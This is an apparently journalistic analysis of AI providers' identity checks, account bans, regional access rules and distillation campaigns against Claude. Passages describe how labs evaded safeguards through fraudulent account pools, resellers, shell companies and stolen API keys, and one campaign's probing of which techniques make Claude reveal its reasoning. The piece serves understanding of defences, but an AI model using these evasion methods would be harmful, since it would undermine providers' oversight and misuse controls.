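Other developers could probably pass the check but refuse to take it. One said OpenAI asked for too much personal information. Another argued that OpenAI had no need to verify him because he already paid by card and his bank had verified him. A third vowed never to comply with a forced ID check, "especially for something like image generation".

A card payment shows that a bank accepted the customer, but it doesn't give OpenAI a portrait to compare with a selfie, and one person can hold several cards. The complaint about payment cards therefore misses the purpose of the check. The objection about image generation is more about whether the check is proportionate. Fake images can do real harm, but a developer who wants pictures for a slideshow may reasonably feel that a passport is a lot to ask for.

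The critics have a stronger case about what happens to the data. In the thread on Russian IDs, a user complained that Persona doesn't disclose how long it keeps people's data or which other databases it consults. The developer whose check took less than a minute found it only slightly more intrusive than showing ID in a shop, but he too wanted more transparency about how the data is used and stored. OpenAI's verification rules detail which documents it accepts, but they don't mention Persona or cover how long either company keeps the images. A separate privacy policy may answer these questions.

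OpenAI has defended the check as a way to reduce misuse. Jake Brill, who leads its integrity product team, has said that Persona screens new users against sanctions lists, with further verification and manual review where needed. This explains why OpenAI wants the information but doesn't address the complaint about storage. Brill's mention of manual review seems to conflict with the support reply to Chenchaohsun, but he was describing the sign-up screening, which may work differently.

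Safety testers may also hesitate because the check requires them to identify themselves to OpenAI before publishing findings that could embarrass the company. This could well deter someone who works anonymously for fear of a government or an employer, though it may not matter to a professor who publishes under her own name.

### What an unverified tester can still do

A researcher who fails the check can still run her 500 prompts on any model she could already use. These older models may be enough for a study of how models have changed over the years. OpenAI support also told Chenchaohsun that some advanced models might become available without verification over time. But a new model probably needs outside testing most in its first weeks, when few people have examined it. If she has to wait several months, many people will have used the model before she can report a dangerous flaw, and OpenAI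 may be about to replace it.

Streaming makes a chat program feel faster, but a researcher collecting 5,000 answers can do without it and wait for each one to finish. Losing reasoning summaries matters more. If a model refuses a harmless question about household chemicals, the summary may show her whether the model misread the question or assumed the user was lying.

Even a verified tester doesn't get everything she might need. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, doesn't provide log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word and so how close it came to giving a different answer. She has to ask the same question many times instead. If the model gives a harmful answer half the time, ten tries produce an estimate with a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and reducing that to 5 takes a hundred tries. Astra's API also has automatic monitoring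 that can stop a conversation for review when the model is working as an agent, and a test that deliberately provokes bad behaviour might trigger it.

The check is easier for people who belong to an institution. A university laboratory needs only one member with an acceptable document, and if that person has a problem, a colleague may be able to act as the representative. Someone testing alone has only their own documents and possibly only one attempt.

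## Distillation through fraudulent accounts

Some customers open thousands of accounts under false names, in some cases to copy a model by distillation. These campaigns give providers their best argument for verifying customers, though someone testing alone under one identity may find the checks excessive.

To distil a model (the teacher), a developer sends it many tasks, saves the answers, and trains a weaker model (the student) to give similar ones. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, and the developer then trains the student to score higher. Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, which is uncontroversial. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

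The most valuable output is usually the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because it shows the student model how to break down a problem. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the saved text less useful for training.

Training a student model may take millions of answers, but providers limit how much each account can use. If the limit were 1,000 requests a day, one account would take about 27 years to collect ten million answers, while 1,000 accounts would take ten days. Spreading the work also makes each account look more ordinary, and the developer loses little if one is banned.

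### The February 2026 disclosure

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for over 150,000, less than 1% of the total.

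That averages about 670 exchanges per account. The researcher with 500 prompts needs 5,000 exchanges for a fairly small study, more than seven times as many, so a cap low enough to stop the average account in these campaigns would also have stopped her. The average is rough, partly because the laboratories bought access from resellers, and some accounts also carried other customers' requests. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed these requests with distillation.

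Anthropic said it had "high confidence" about which laboratory was behind each campaign. It compared IP addresses, request metadata, and the servers the requests came from. It said the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek, whose accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and compared its timing with the company's public product plans. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

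Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic published the totals, the abilities each laboratory sought and an approximation of one prompt, but no logs, IP addresses or account records. A reader could look up MiniMax's release dates but couldn't compare them with the traffic. Anthropic said that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, but it didn't name the partners.

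None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. A company may have legal or political reasons to say nothing, so their silence isn't an admission.

Anthropic also has an interest in making the accusation. It competes with all three laboratories and supports US limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and it used the campaigns to argue for those limits in its post. But other American companies have made similar claims. According to Just Security, an online journal on law and security policy, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in February that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. OpenAI also competes with the Chinese laboratories, but it has its own logs. Large-scale distillation therefore very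 likely took place, but the exact figures for Claude come only from Anthropic.

It is harder to tell how much the laboratories gained. Interconnects' newsletter article on the February disclosure, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, treats this as the core question. Anthropic later said its own experiments had produced large improvements from fewer exchanges than the laboratories had collected. Those experiments show such gains are possible, but they do not show how much of any Chinese model's ability came from Claude.

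### The campaigns grew

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation in a letter to US senators. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026) reports that the letter described nearly 29 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba.

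The two periods overlap, but even if all 29 million exchanges reported in the letter took place in May and early June, another 122 million must have followed in the next eight weeks, or about 2.2 million a day. That is more than three times the earlier rate. Either the campaign grew quickly or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

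Anthropic named seven Chinese laboratories in September and gave enough detail about some of them to calculate how heavily they used each account. The table includes the earlier disclosures for comparison.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories, February disclosure | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 | Unknown |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 29 million | 25,000 | 1,160 | 26 |
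| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 | 860 |
| Moonshot, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | 2,800 | 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 | 13 |

Most of these totals are rounded, and the calculation assumes that the listed accounts carried all the listed traffic. Even so, use per account varies more than a hundredfold. Moonshot's accounts were about as active as a person who asks Claude a few questions a day. If the researcher spread her 5,000 requests over a week, she would send about 700 a day, more per account than any campaign in the table except Alibaba's on its busiest day.

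Some of Moonshot's traffic came from its own customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed their requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as coming from its own Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. It says DeepSeek did the same with selected users of coding tools. If this is right, a safety researcher who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service during that period may have measured Claude without knowing it.

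The September report has the same weakness as the February post. Anthropic gave no web domains or network addresses that other companies could look up for the distillation campaigns, although it listed some for a network of fake dating apps.

### Which checks would have stopped them?

A phone check would probably have stopped none of these campaigns, because fake verifications are cheap. Buying them for the 24,000 accounts in the February disclosure would have cost about $6,200 at the average American price, while the 16 million exchanges would have cost $160,000 even at one cent each. A country check wouldn't have worked much better, because most of the accounts in Moonshot's network appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, where Anthropic offers Claude.

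Requiring an identity document would have been a more serious obstacle. If Anthropic had required a different person's passport for every account, the laboratories and their resellers would have needed 24,000 passports for the campaigns in the February disclosure. But Zhipu used only 273 accounts, and a large company could perhaps find that many willing people. Document checks are therefore likely to work better against campaigns that spread their traffic across many accounts than against those that use a few accounts heavily.

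There is some evidence from practice, though it isn't a clean test. Anthropic began asking some users for documents in April 2026, according to TMTPost's *Claude封号简史* (2026), a Chinese history of Claude bans. Sellers on Telegram were soon offering accounts that they claimed had already passed the check. The Alibaba campaign reached its greatest measured scale after April, so checking some accounts didn't stop it, though checking all of them might have made it smaller.

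Some of the traffic bypassed sign-up checks. Resellers often used API keys stolen from legitimate customers, who had already passed any checks that applied to them. SenseTime, another of the seven laboratories, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Checks on its own staff would not have prevented this, because it didn't need an account to get the data.

An ownership check works against a company that applies in its own name or through a subsidiary it admits to owning. Anthropic had already barred Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries before it disclosed the first campaigns, and the laboratories it accused had used resellers to hide their identities. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious links to it. A check that relied on what the shell company said about its owners would probably have missed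 the connection. A longer investigation might have found it, but a provider can't investigate every small company that wants an API key.

These checks could still make distillation slower and more expensive, and a document check probably would. But the campaigns are much stronger evidence that providers need to detect coordinated accounts than that they should ask every customer for a passport. Anthropic's practice partly reflects this. It can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. This spares most honest customers the check, but it only works if Anthropic notices the suspicious activity.

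### What reduced the copying

Banning accounts wasn't enough to stop distillation. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated that new methods had reduced the data collected by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reported that this estimate was based on how much of Claude's reasoning distillers extracted.

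The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three groups of measures. The first limits how reasoning data can move between accounts. The second is a two-stage classifier that sorts requests and blocks attempts to extract reasoning. The third discourages repeated attempts through bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. Anthropic banned some accounts less than two hours after they began distilling. All the measures apply after sign-up, so they don't require Anthropic to know a customer's name or nationality.

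KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that nobody has independently audited Anthropic's figures and that attackers may have moved to other providers. Something similar had already happened with Zhipu. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cybersecurity abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model at the time, because the safeguards made the results worse. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker protection.

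Zhipu's GLM-5.3 partly shows how useful those abilities were. A US government centre judged it the most capable open-weight model to date for cybersecurity, according to The Tribune. The provider whose model it learned from cannot control how people use it. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's October claims.

### 11.4 million bans

Anthropic bans accounts for much more than distillation. On its transparency page, it reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026). ITHome's *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* (2026), citing the page's 23 July version, gives a figure of 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. The table also shows the share of bans that were appealed and the share of appeals that succeeded.

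| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the latest period, and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them.

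The 10.6% success rate among appeals is probably higher than the share of all bans that were mistakes, because people who appeal aren't a random sample of those who lose their accounts. An honest customer who depends on Claude for work has more reason to appeal than a fraudster who would have to write 5,000 letters to appeal 5,000 bans.

The 42,000 successful appeals, which are 0.4% of all bans, count only the mistakes that users appealed and Anthropic overturned. About 11 million bans led to no appeal. If 1% of those were wrong, there would be another 110,000 wrongful bans, more than twice the number that Anthropic overturned. Some honest users give up, and others may have no working way to appeal. ITHome describes a customer who saw only a message that the account would stay closed, with no form to fill in.

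Reviewers can also restore an account by mistake or uphold a wrongful ban. TMTPost reports that users in mainland China, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, share templates for appeal letters, and that at least one got an account back this way. That appeal counts as a success even though the user was probably not entitled to the account. Other people have sent several appeals and received only a general statement that they had broken the rules. To estimate the rate of wrongful bans, someone would have to review the evidence for a random sample of banned accounts, including those whose owners never appealed.

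The total number of bans doesn't show how common distillation is either, because Anthropic gives one figure for all bans, whether for breaking its usage policy, its consumer or commercial terms, or its regional rules. In October it said it had banned "tens of thousands" of accounts linked to distillation. Even if that meant 99,000, it would be less than 1% of the bans in the first half of the year. One user in China expected to lose his account because of his location, but told other users that Anthropic had closed it because it thought he was under 18.

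Anthropic's share prospectus attributed 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to customers it later found had broken its rules, according to Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026). That is $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion of its $33.242 billion revenue. Anthropic said it needs time to find and investigate violations, and it counts these customers' payments as revenue until it restricts their access. The percentage covers violations of every kind, so it isn't an estimate of what distillers paid.

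The figure gives an idea of how long some customers can operate before a provider stops them, since they had time to spend well over a billion dollars. Spending on that scale also gives Anthropic a financial reason to act slowly, though the company says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from malicious networks.

### When a safety test looks like distillation

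Anthropic says it recognizes distillation by the pattern of requests, because a single prompt can look harmless. The company looks for a very large number of requests on a few subjects, highly repetitive prompts, and content that would be useful for training a model. The researcher's study fits much of this description, because she sends each of her 500 prompts ten times and they all concern one narrow question, when a model refuses.

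Other common research methods resemble what Anthropic found in the campaigns. DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria, and safety researchers often use one model to grade another's answers because grading thousands by hand takes too long. DeepSeek also sent questions about dissidents and authoritarian rule, as researchers studying political censorship would. In another campaign, a laboratory sent over 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique, to find out which made Claude reveal its reasoning. A red team measuring how well Anthropic protects that reasoning might run almost the same experiment.

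The laboratory used what it learned for a larger campaign, whereas a red team would have reported its findings. A classifier given only the requests can't distinguish the two cases. Comparing accounts provides better evidence, because an honest tester normally uses one account under her own name and doesn't coordinate with hundreds of others. Verification therefore helps testers, because knowing an account's owner and purpose gives the provider a reason to investigate before banning it.

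Anthropic reports a false positive rate below 0.1% for its distillation classifier. If this means the classifier wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests, a customer who sends 5,000 ordinary requests should expect fewer than five false alarms. But the researcher's requests aren't ordinary, and the rate for people who do safety testing could be much higher than the average for all customers. Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September, according to KultureGeek. A tester blocked by mistake may therefore have to pay for answers she never receives.

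Verification can also make access harder for legitimate testers. In February Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters most often exploited those routes. Universities and small safety organisations are likely to use the same routes.

There seems to be no publicly documented case of a provider banning a safety tester for suspected distillation. The lack of cases is weak evidence that such bans don't happen, because Anthropic doesn't publish the reasons for individual bans and a banned tester may never learn which detector flagged her account.

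The closest documented problem concerns a related safeguard in Claude Fable 5. In June 2026, Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quoted Anthropic's plan to limit, without telling users, the model's help with developing competing models. The methods included changing the user's prompt and altering the model's behaviour directly. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It said its measures against distillation, unlike these, would be visible.

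The risk was small for most customers, but AI researchers were probably much more likely than others to trigger the safeguard. A hidden change is also worse for a tester than a refusal, because she might publish the altered answers as evidence of how the normal model behaves. Anthropic changed course within days and said it would tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Fortune). A tester who gets such a notice can at least leave the affected answers out of her results.

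## Anthropic's regional rules and passport checks

Anthropic's regional rule used to depend on where people used Claude. In its March 2024 terms for businesses using Claude through Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) allowed use only "in the countries and regions Anthropic currently supports". In 2025, an Anthropic help page still described Claude's website as open only to customers physically located in those places. Such a rule would allow a Chinese company's office in Singapore to be a customer while excluding a German tourist in Shanghai.

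Anthropic has since started asking who controls a user's employer, and it asks some users for a passport. Its written policy doesn't exclude users by nationality, but some people have lost their accounts soon after showing a Russian or Chinese passport.

### The ownership rule of 2025

On 4 September 2025 Anthropic barred organisations that are subject to control from an unsupported region through their ownership, wherever they operate. The ban covers any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions.

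Anthropic's main reason for the rule was that a company under Chinese control may be legally required to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if it opens an office abroad. Anthropic added that the staff's personal preferences make little difference, which would explain why the rule ignores them. It also feared that subsidiaries would use Claude to build products that ended up serving hostile armies and intelligence services, or would distil it to compete with American firms.

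This argument is fairly strong for China, the only country the announcement names. But the rule covers every place missing from Anthropic's list, and Ethiopia was missing in April 2026. A Kenyan company with an Ethiopian parent is therefore treated the same as a subsidiary of Alibaba, although the announcement gives no reason to think Ethiopia would make the company hand over data. Anthropic may have other reasons for leaving Ethiopia off the list, but they would justify the ownership rule only if they also applied to Ethiopian-owned companies abroad. A licensing problem within Ethiopia, for example, wouldn't apply to those companies.

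Anthropic's announcement also doesn't specify how to count indirect shares toward the 50% threshold. If a Beijing company owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of a Singapore software firm, multiplying the shares gives the Beijing company 36% of the firm, which is below the threshold. But the Beijing company still controls the firm, because it can outvote the holding company's other owners, and the holding company can outvote the firm's other owners. The announcement's broader wording about control would probably cover this firm anyway.

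In International Business Times' *US AI Giant Anthropic Bars Chinese-owned Entities*, Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who works on the AI industry, called Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company. He expected a modest commercial effect because many Chinese groups had already turned to local models. An Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Within hours, the Chinese developer Zhipu offered Claude's customers a kit for switching to its own model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. The article also noted that Anthropic hadn't explained how it would enforce the rule on customers of cloud resellers.

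### The identity check of 2026

Anthropic's ownership rule applies to companies, but in April 2026 Anthropic also began checking the identities of some individual users. A spokesperson said the check applied to "a small number of cases" where activity suggested possible fraud or abuse, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*.

For this check, Anthropic accepts a passport, a driving licence, a state or provincial ID card, or a national identity card. The document must be a physical original that is legible, undamaged and in date, with a photo of the holder. Anthropic refuses photocopies, scans, screenshots, photos of a photo, digital IDs and temporary paper IDs. It also refuses library cards, bank cards, student cards and employee badges, though the last two would best support a tester's claim to be a researcher.

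Anthropic's identity check is more lenient than OpenAI's, which locked Chenchaohsun out. A user whose photo is blurred gets several attempts and can switch to another document. One version of the help page, apparently the newer one, also covers organisations, which must give their legal name, address, registration number and a representative's ID.

Anthropic added the check to its privacy policy on 8 July. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes the new clause, which allows Anthropic to collect an image of the document, the details on it, a photo or video of the user, a facial geometry template (measurements that let software recognise a face) and the result of the check. The clause applies "in certain circumstances", which the policy doesn't define.

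According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said in June that the policy change concerned a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and that the ID check gave them a way to appeal. Anthropic writes more broadly on its help page that users may see the prompt when they try to use certain capabilities or as part of routine checks. A researcher who gets the prompt therefore can't tell whether Anthropic suspects her of something.

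The clause also includes the words "if you choose to do so", but UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* reports that users may be unable to send requests until they complete the passport check.

### What the November policy covers

A new version of Anthropic's Supported Regions Policy took effect on 12 November 2026. 72news.ru's *Создатель нейросети Claude запретил доступ компаниям из России* (2026) quotes its basic principle that any country or region not on the list is unsupported. A user must then pass three tests.

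Anthropic's regional rules set three tests. Under the first, which is older than the others, the user must be physically in a supported place. Under the second, the user's organisation must be registered and headquartered in supported places. Under the third, people or companies from unsupported places must not hold majority control of the organisation. An organisation that fails the second or third test can't use Claude anywhere, even through staff who work in a supported country.

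The second test can be harsh. As izvestia.kiev.ua points out, a company registered in the excluded city of Zaporizhzhia can't use Claude even if its staff have moved to another part of Ukraine or abroad. This is probably because the exclusion was drawn along regional borders for sanctions purposes. The reasons Anthropic gave in 2025 don't explain it, since a firm in a Ukrainian-held city is unlikely to answer to Russian intelligence.

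The third test may be wider than the 2025 rule, whose 50% example mentioned only companies as owners. CNews' *Мы запрещаем вам все* (2026) reports that the new policy counts individuals too. 72news.ru describes these individuals as citizens of unsupported states, while CNews and Kommersant write of people "from" those states, which could mean residents. If citizenship counts, rather than residence, the policy bars a software company in Auckland owned by a Russian citizen who has lived there for ten years.

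Anthropic published an explanation on 8 October calling the new version a clarification, according to The Geek. That is mostly fair, since the ownership rule was already a year old. Al-Manar's *أنثروبيك توضح قيود استخدام Claude في روسيا والصين* (2026), a reposted article from the Russian broadcaster RT, relays a claim by the Russian technology site Rozetked that a version dated 12 May contained the same provisions. This third-hand claim fits Anthropic's account. The clarification could still surprise a customer who had never heard of the ownership rule.

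The policy covers Claude's website, its coding and office tools, the API, and Claude models sold through cloud platforms and authorised resellers. The policy's wording answers the question that Tom's Hardware raised in 2025, but the press accounts don't explain how a cloud company would find out who owns its customers. A change to the usage policy that took effect on the same day may help. It forbids businesses that build Claude into their own services from misrepresenting who their end users are, according to iXBT's *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026). Clause D.2 of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* also binds both the customer and the customer's users to the regional policy.

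The timing was probably related to Anthropic's public share sale. Vedomosti's *Около 90% российских пользователей Claude могли столкнуться с ограничениями* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion on 9 November, three days before the policy took effect. Kommersant reports that Anthropic itself linked the stricter rules to the offering and wanted to remove customers who broke its regional policy. Vedomosti attributes the link to outside experts, one of whom thought investors would dislike a company that didn't enforce its own rules.

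### Four testers

The table applies the three tests to four people who might want to run the study with 500 prompts. It assumes that the Russian works for an independent New Zealand company and that the European university is in Germany.

| Tester | In a supported place? | Employer based in one? | Employer free of control from an unsupported one? | Allowed by the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan academic in Nairobi | If Kenya is listed | If Kenya is listed | Yes | Probably |
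| Russian citizen on a New Zealand visa | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese citizen at a European university | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Employee of a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The Kenyan academic should first check whether Kenya is on the list. 72news.ru names eleven missing countries, and Kenya isn't one of them, but the article may not be complete because it also leaves out Ethiopia, which was missing in April. If Kenya is listed, she can run her study from Nairobi. If Ethiopia is still unlisted, she would have to stop during a conference in Addis Ababa, because she would fail the first test there. If she took a job with a research body headquartered in Addis Ababa, the policy would bar her employer even if she worked from Nairobi. None of the reported bans involves a Kenyan, but that is only mildly reassuring because most of the coverage comes from outlets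 with a particular interest in Russia or China.

A Reddit user who said he was a Russian living in New Zealand on a four-year visa wrote that he paid for Claude and used it for his job and personal projects. Meduza reports that Anthropic asked him to verify his identity and blocked his account immediately after he uploaded his Russian passport. Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days earlier. The reports don't name his employer. If he worked remotely for a company in Moscow, Anthropic's policy would bar him from using Claude for that job, regardless of his visa.

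The written rules are just as favourable to the Chinese citizen. A German university is neither based in China nor under Chinese control, and none of the three tests depends on her passport. Her position would be less clear if she were a visiting scholar still employed by a university in Beijing. The policy bars the Beijing university wherever its staff are, and it might be hard to tell which university she was running the study for.

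User reports are more mixed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes one paying user who passed the check with a Chinese passport and lost access later. Another passed a review on 31 October but failed a second on 12 November, the day the new policy took effect, and lost the account. Others kept using Claude after checks that involved Chinese passports. The article doesn't give these users' locations or employers, so the Chinese citizen in Germany can't tell which of them, if any, were in her position. The user who failed the second review, for example, might have been living in Shanghai or working for a Chinese company in Berlin.

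The employee in Singapore is the only one of the four whom the policy clearly excludes, but checking her passport wouldn't reveal this. She might hold a Singaporean or British passport, which Anthropic accepts. Only information about her firm, such as the registration number that Anthropic requests from organisations, would show the problem. Singapore matters in practice because companies use a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries there to obtain American technology, according to the Financial Times, as cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

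It is less clear whether she could test Claude at home, on her own account and in her own time. 72news.ru describes the restriction as covering all employees of a barred organisation, while The Geek describes it as covering only the organisation itself. The Geek's reading fits Anthropic's stated reasons better, since a private hobby project doesn't obviously give her employer anything. But Anthropic could hardly tell from the prompts whether the project was private. No user in the press reports describes losing an account because of who owns their employer, though such a user might never learn the reason.

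### Did the passports cause the bans?

The press began covering the complaints at the end of October. People with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia described problems similar to those of the user in New Zealand. The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов* (2026) covers another case in which the user was apparently in Russia, where Claude isn't available to anyone, so the location rule is enough to explain that ban. The cases in New Zealand, Georgia and Armenia are harder to explain if those users gave a full account of what happened.

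The timing is the best evidence that the passports mattered. Several users lost access immediately after uploading theirs. The upload gave Anthropic only a few new facts, and the country of issue is the most obvious one to act on. Meduza also reports that the bans affected people outside Russia who had no residence permit elsewhere. That would be consistent with Anthropic treating a passport as evidence of location unless something else shows otherwise, which for many Russians abroad would work much like a nationality test.

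On the other hand, Anthropic says most people who get the check have already done something that looked suspicious, so they aren't a random sample of users. Suppose 1,000 Russians in New Zealand use Claude, and 50 of them opened their accounts before they left Russia. Anthropic might notice where those accounts were opened, ask the owners for ID and close 45 of them. All 45 would truthfully report that they lost their accounts after showing a Russian passport, even if Anthropic would have closed the accounts whatever document they showed. The other 950 would not have been checked, so they would have no reason to post about it.

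This is plausible because an apparently earlier version of Anthropic's help page lists "account creation from an unsupported location" as a reason for a ban after verification. The newer version gives only repeated violations of the usage policy or terms of service as examples, but the terms include the regional rules, so the same reason could still apply.

Anthropic had also been closing accounts over location for several weeks. According to iXBT's *Anthropic массово блокирует аккаунты Claude за VPN* (2026), users in Hong Kong reported sudden bans at the start of October, and one received a letter mentioning "suspicious signals". The user in Georgia later published a letter attributing his ban to "a large number of signals". Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified that letter. If both letters are genuine, "signals"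 may be Anthropic's standard wording, in which case it would not be evidence about passports.

UA.News mentions users who passed verification with Russian driving licences, and several Chinese passport holders kept their access. If these accounts are accurate, Anthropic doesn't automatically reject everyone whose document comes from an unsupported country. It could still count such a document against the user along with other evidence.

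The only figures come from Ivan Kopylov, the technical lead of the Russian company MWS AI. He estimated that about nine in ten active accounts of users from Russia had faced restrictions, from a request for ID to a complete block, and that fewer than 5% of users asked for ID passed the check. Vedomosti's report gives no method for either number. Even if both are right, they don't show how much a Russian passport matters, because most users from Russia are presumably in Russia, and Anthropic could reject them under its location rule alone. A pass rate for Russians who live in supported countries would be much more useful.

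A poll of users on Reddit or Telegram would not settle the matter either, because the respondents would be self-selected and nobody could confirm where they lived.

Anthropic could use its own records to check whether holders of Russian passports lost access more often than holders of, say, Brazilian ones, by comparing accounts that it flagged for the same reason in the same country. It hasn't published such a comparison. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza reported them on 29 October. The Insider sent the company a question, but its article contains no reply. Anthropic had released no total for identity checks or for the bans that followed by 12 November, according to EconoTimes. Vedomosti's report of 30 November contains no response from Anthropic either.

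It seems likely that Anthropic wrongly banned at least a few Russians who met its written rules, and fairly likely that their passports contributed. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that Anthropic bans people for being Russian.

### What an appeal offers

Users who run out of attempts at Anthropic's identity check because of a blurred photo or an expired document can ask for help through a form. If Anthropic bans an account after its owner completes the check, the owner has to file an appeal, and Anthropic's safeguards team can look at the verification record that Persona holds.

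An appeal seems to suit the Russian in New Zealand, whose visa would show that he lives in a supported country. But the help page doesn't specify whether a visa, a lease or a letter from an employer would count. The letter to the user in Georgia didn't identify the rule he had broken, so he had to guess what to rebut. UA.News reports that some people in supported countries have appealed without success. In AppleInsider.ru's *Меня заблокировали в Claude* (2026), a columnist writes that Anthropic paused his account on 1 October over "unusual activity". He was promised an answer within ten days, and in less than three he was told that the account would stay closed and that the decision was final.

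About one in ten appeals succeeded in the first half of 2026, but that figure covers bans of every kind and predates the October complaints, so it is a poor guide to a passport holder's chances. The employee in Singapore has even less chance, because an appeal can correct a mistake about her, but Anthropic hasn't made a mistake if her firm has a Chinese majority owner.

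## The US export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. This applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The order excluded people for their citizenship alone, which Anthropic's written policy doesn't do.

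Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, which lets organisations use Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix flaws in their software.

The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it turned off both models for all customers, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

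### How a prompt could count as an export

American companies need a government licence to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs this system, mostly through published rules. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company at once by sending it a private letter, which export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but it had never used one as broadly as in this order.

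The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter as requiring a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic failed to comply. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an organisation incorporated outside the United States. The term therefore covers a British engineer who has worked in San Francisco for five years on a temporary visa, but not a Russian citizen with a green card.

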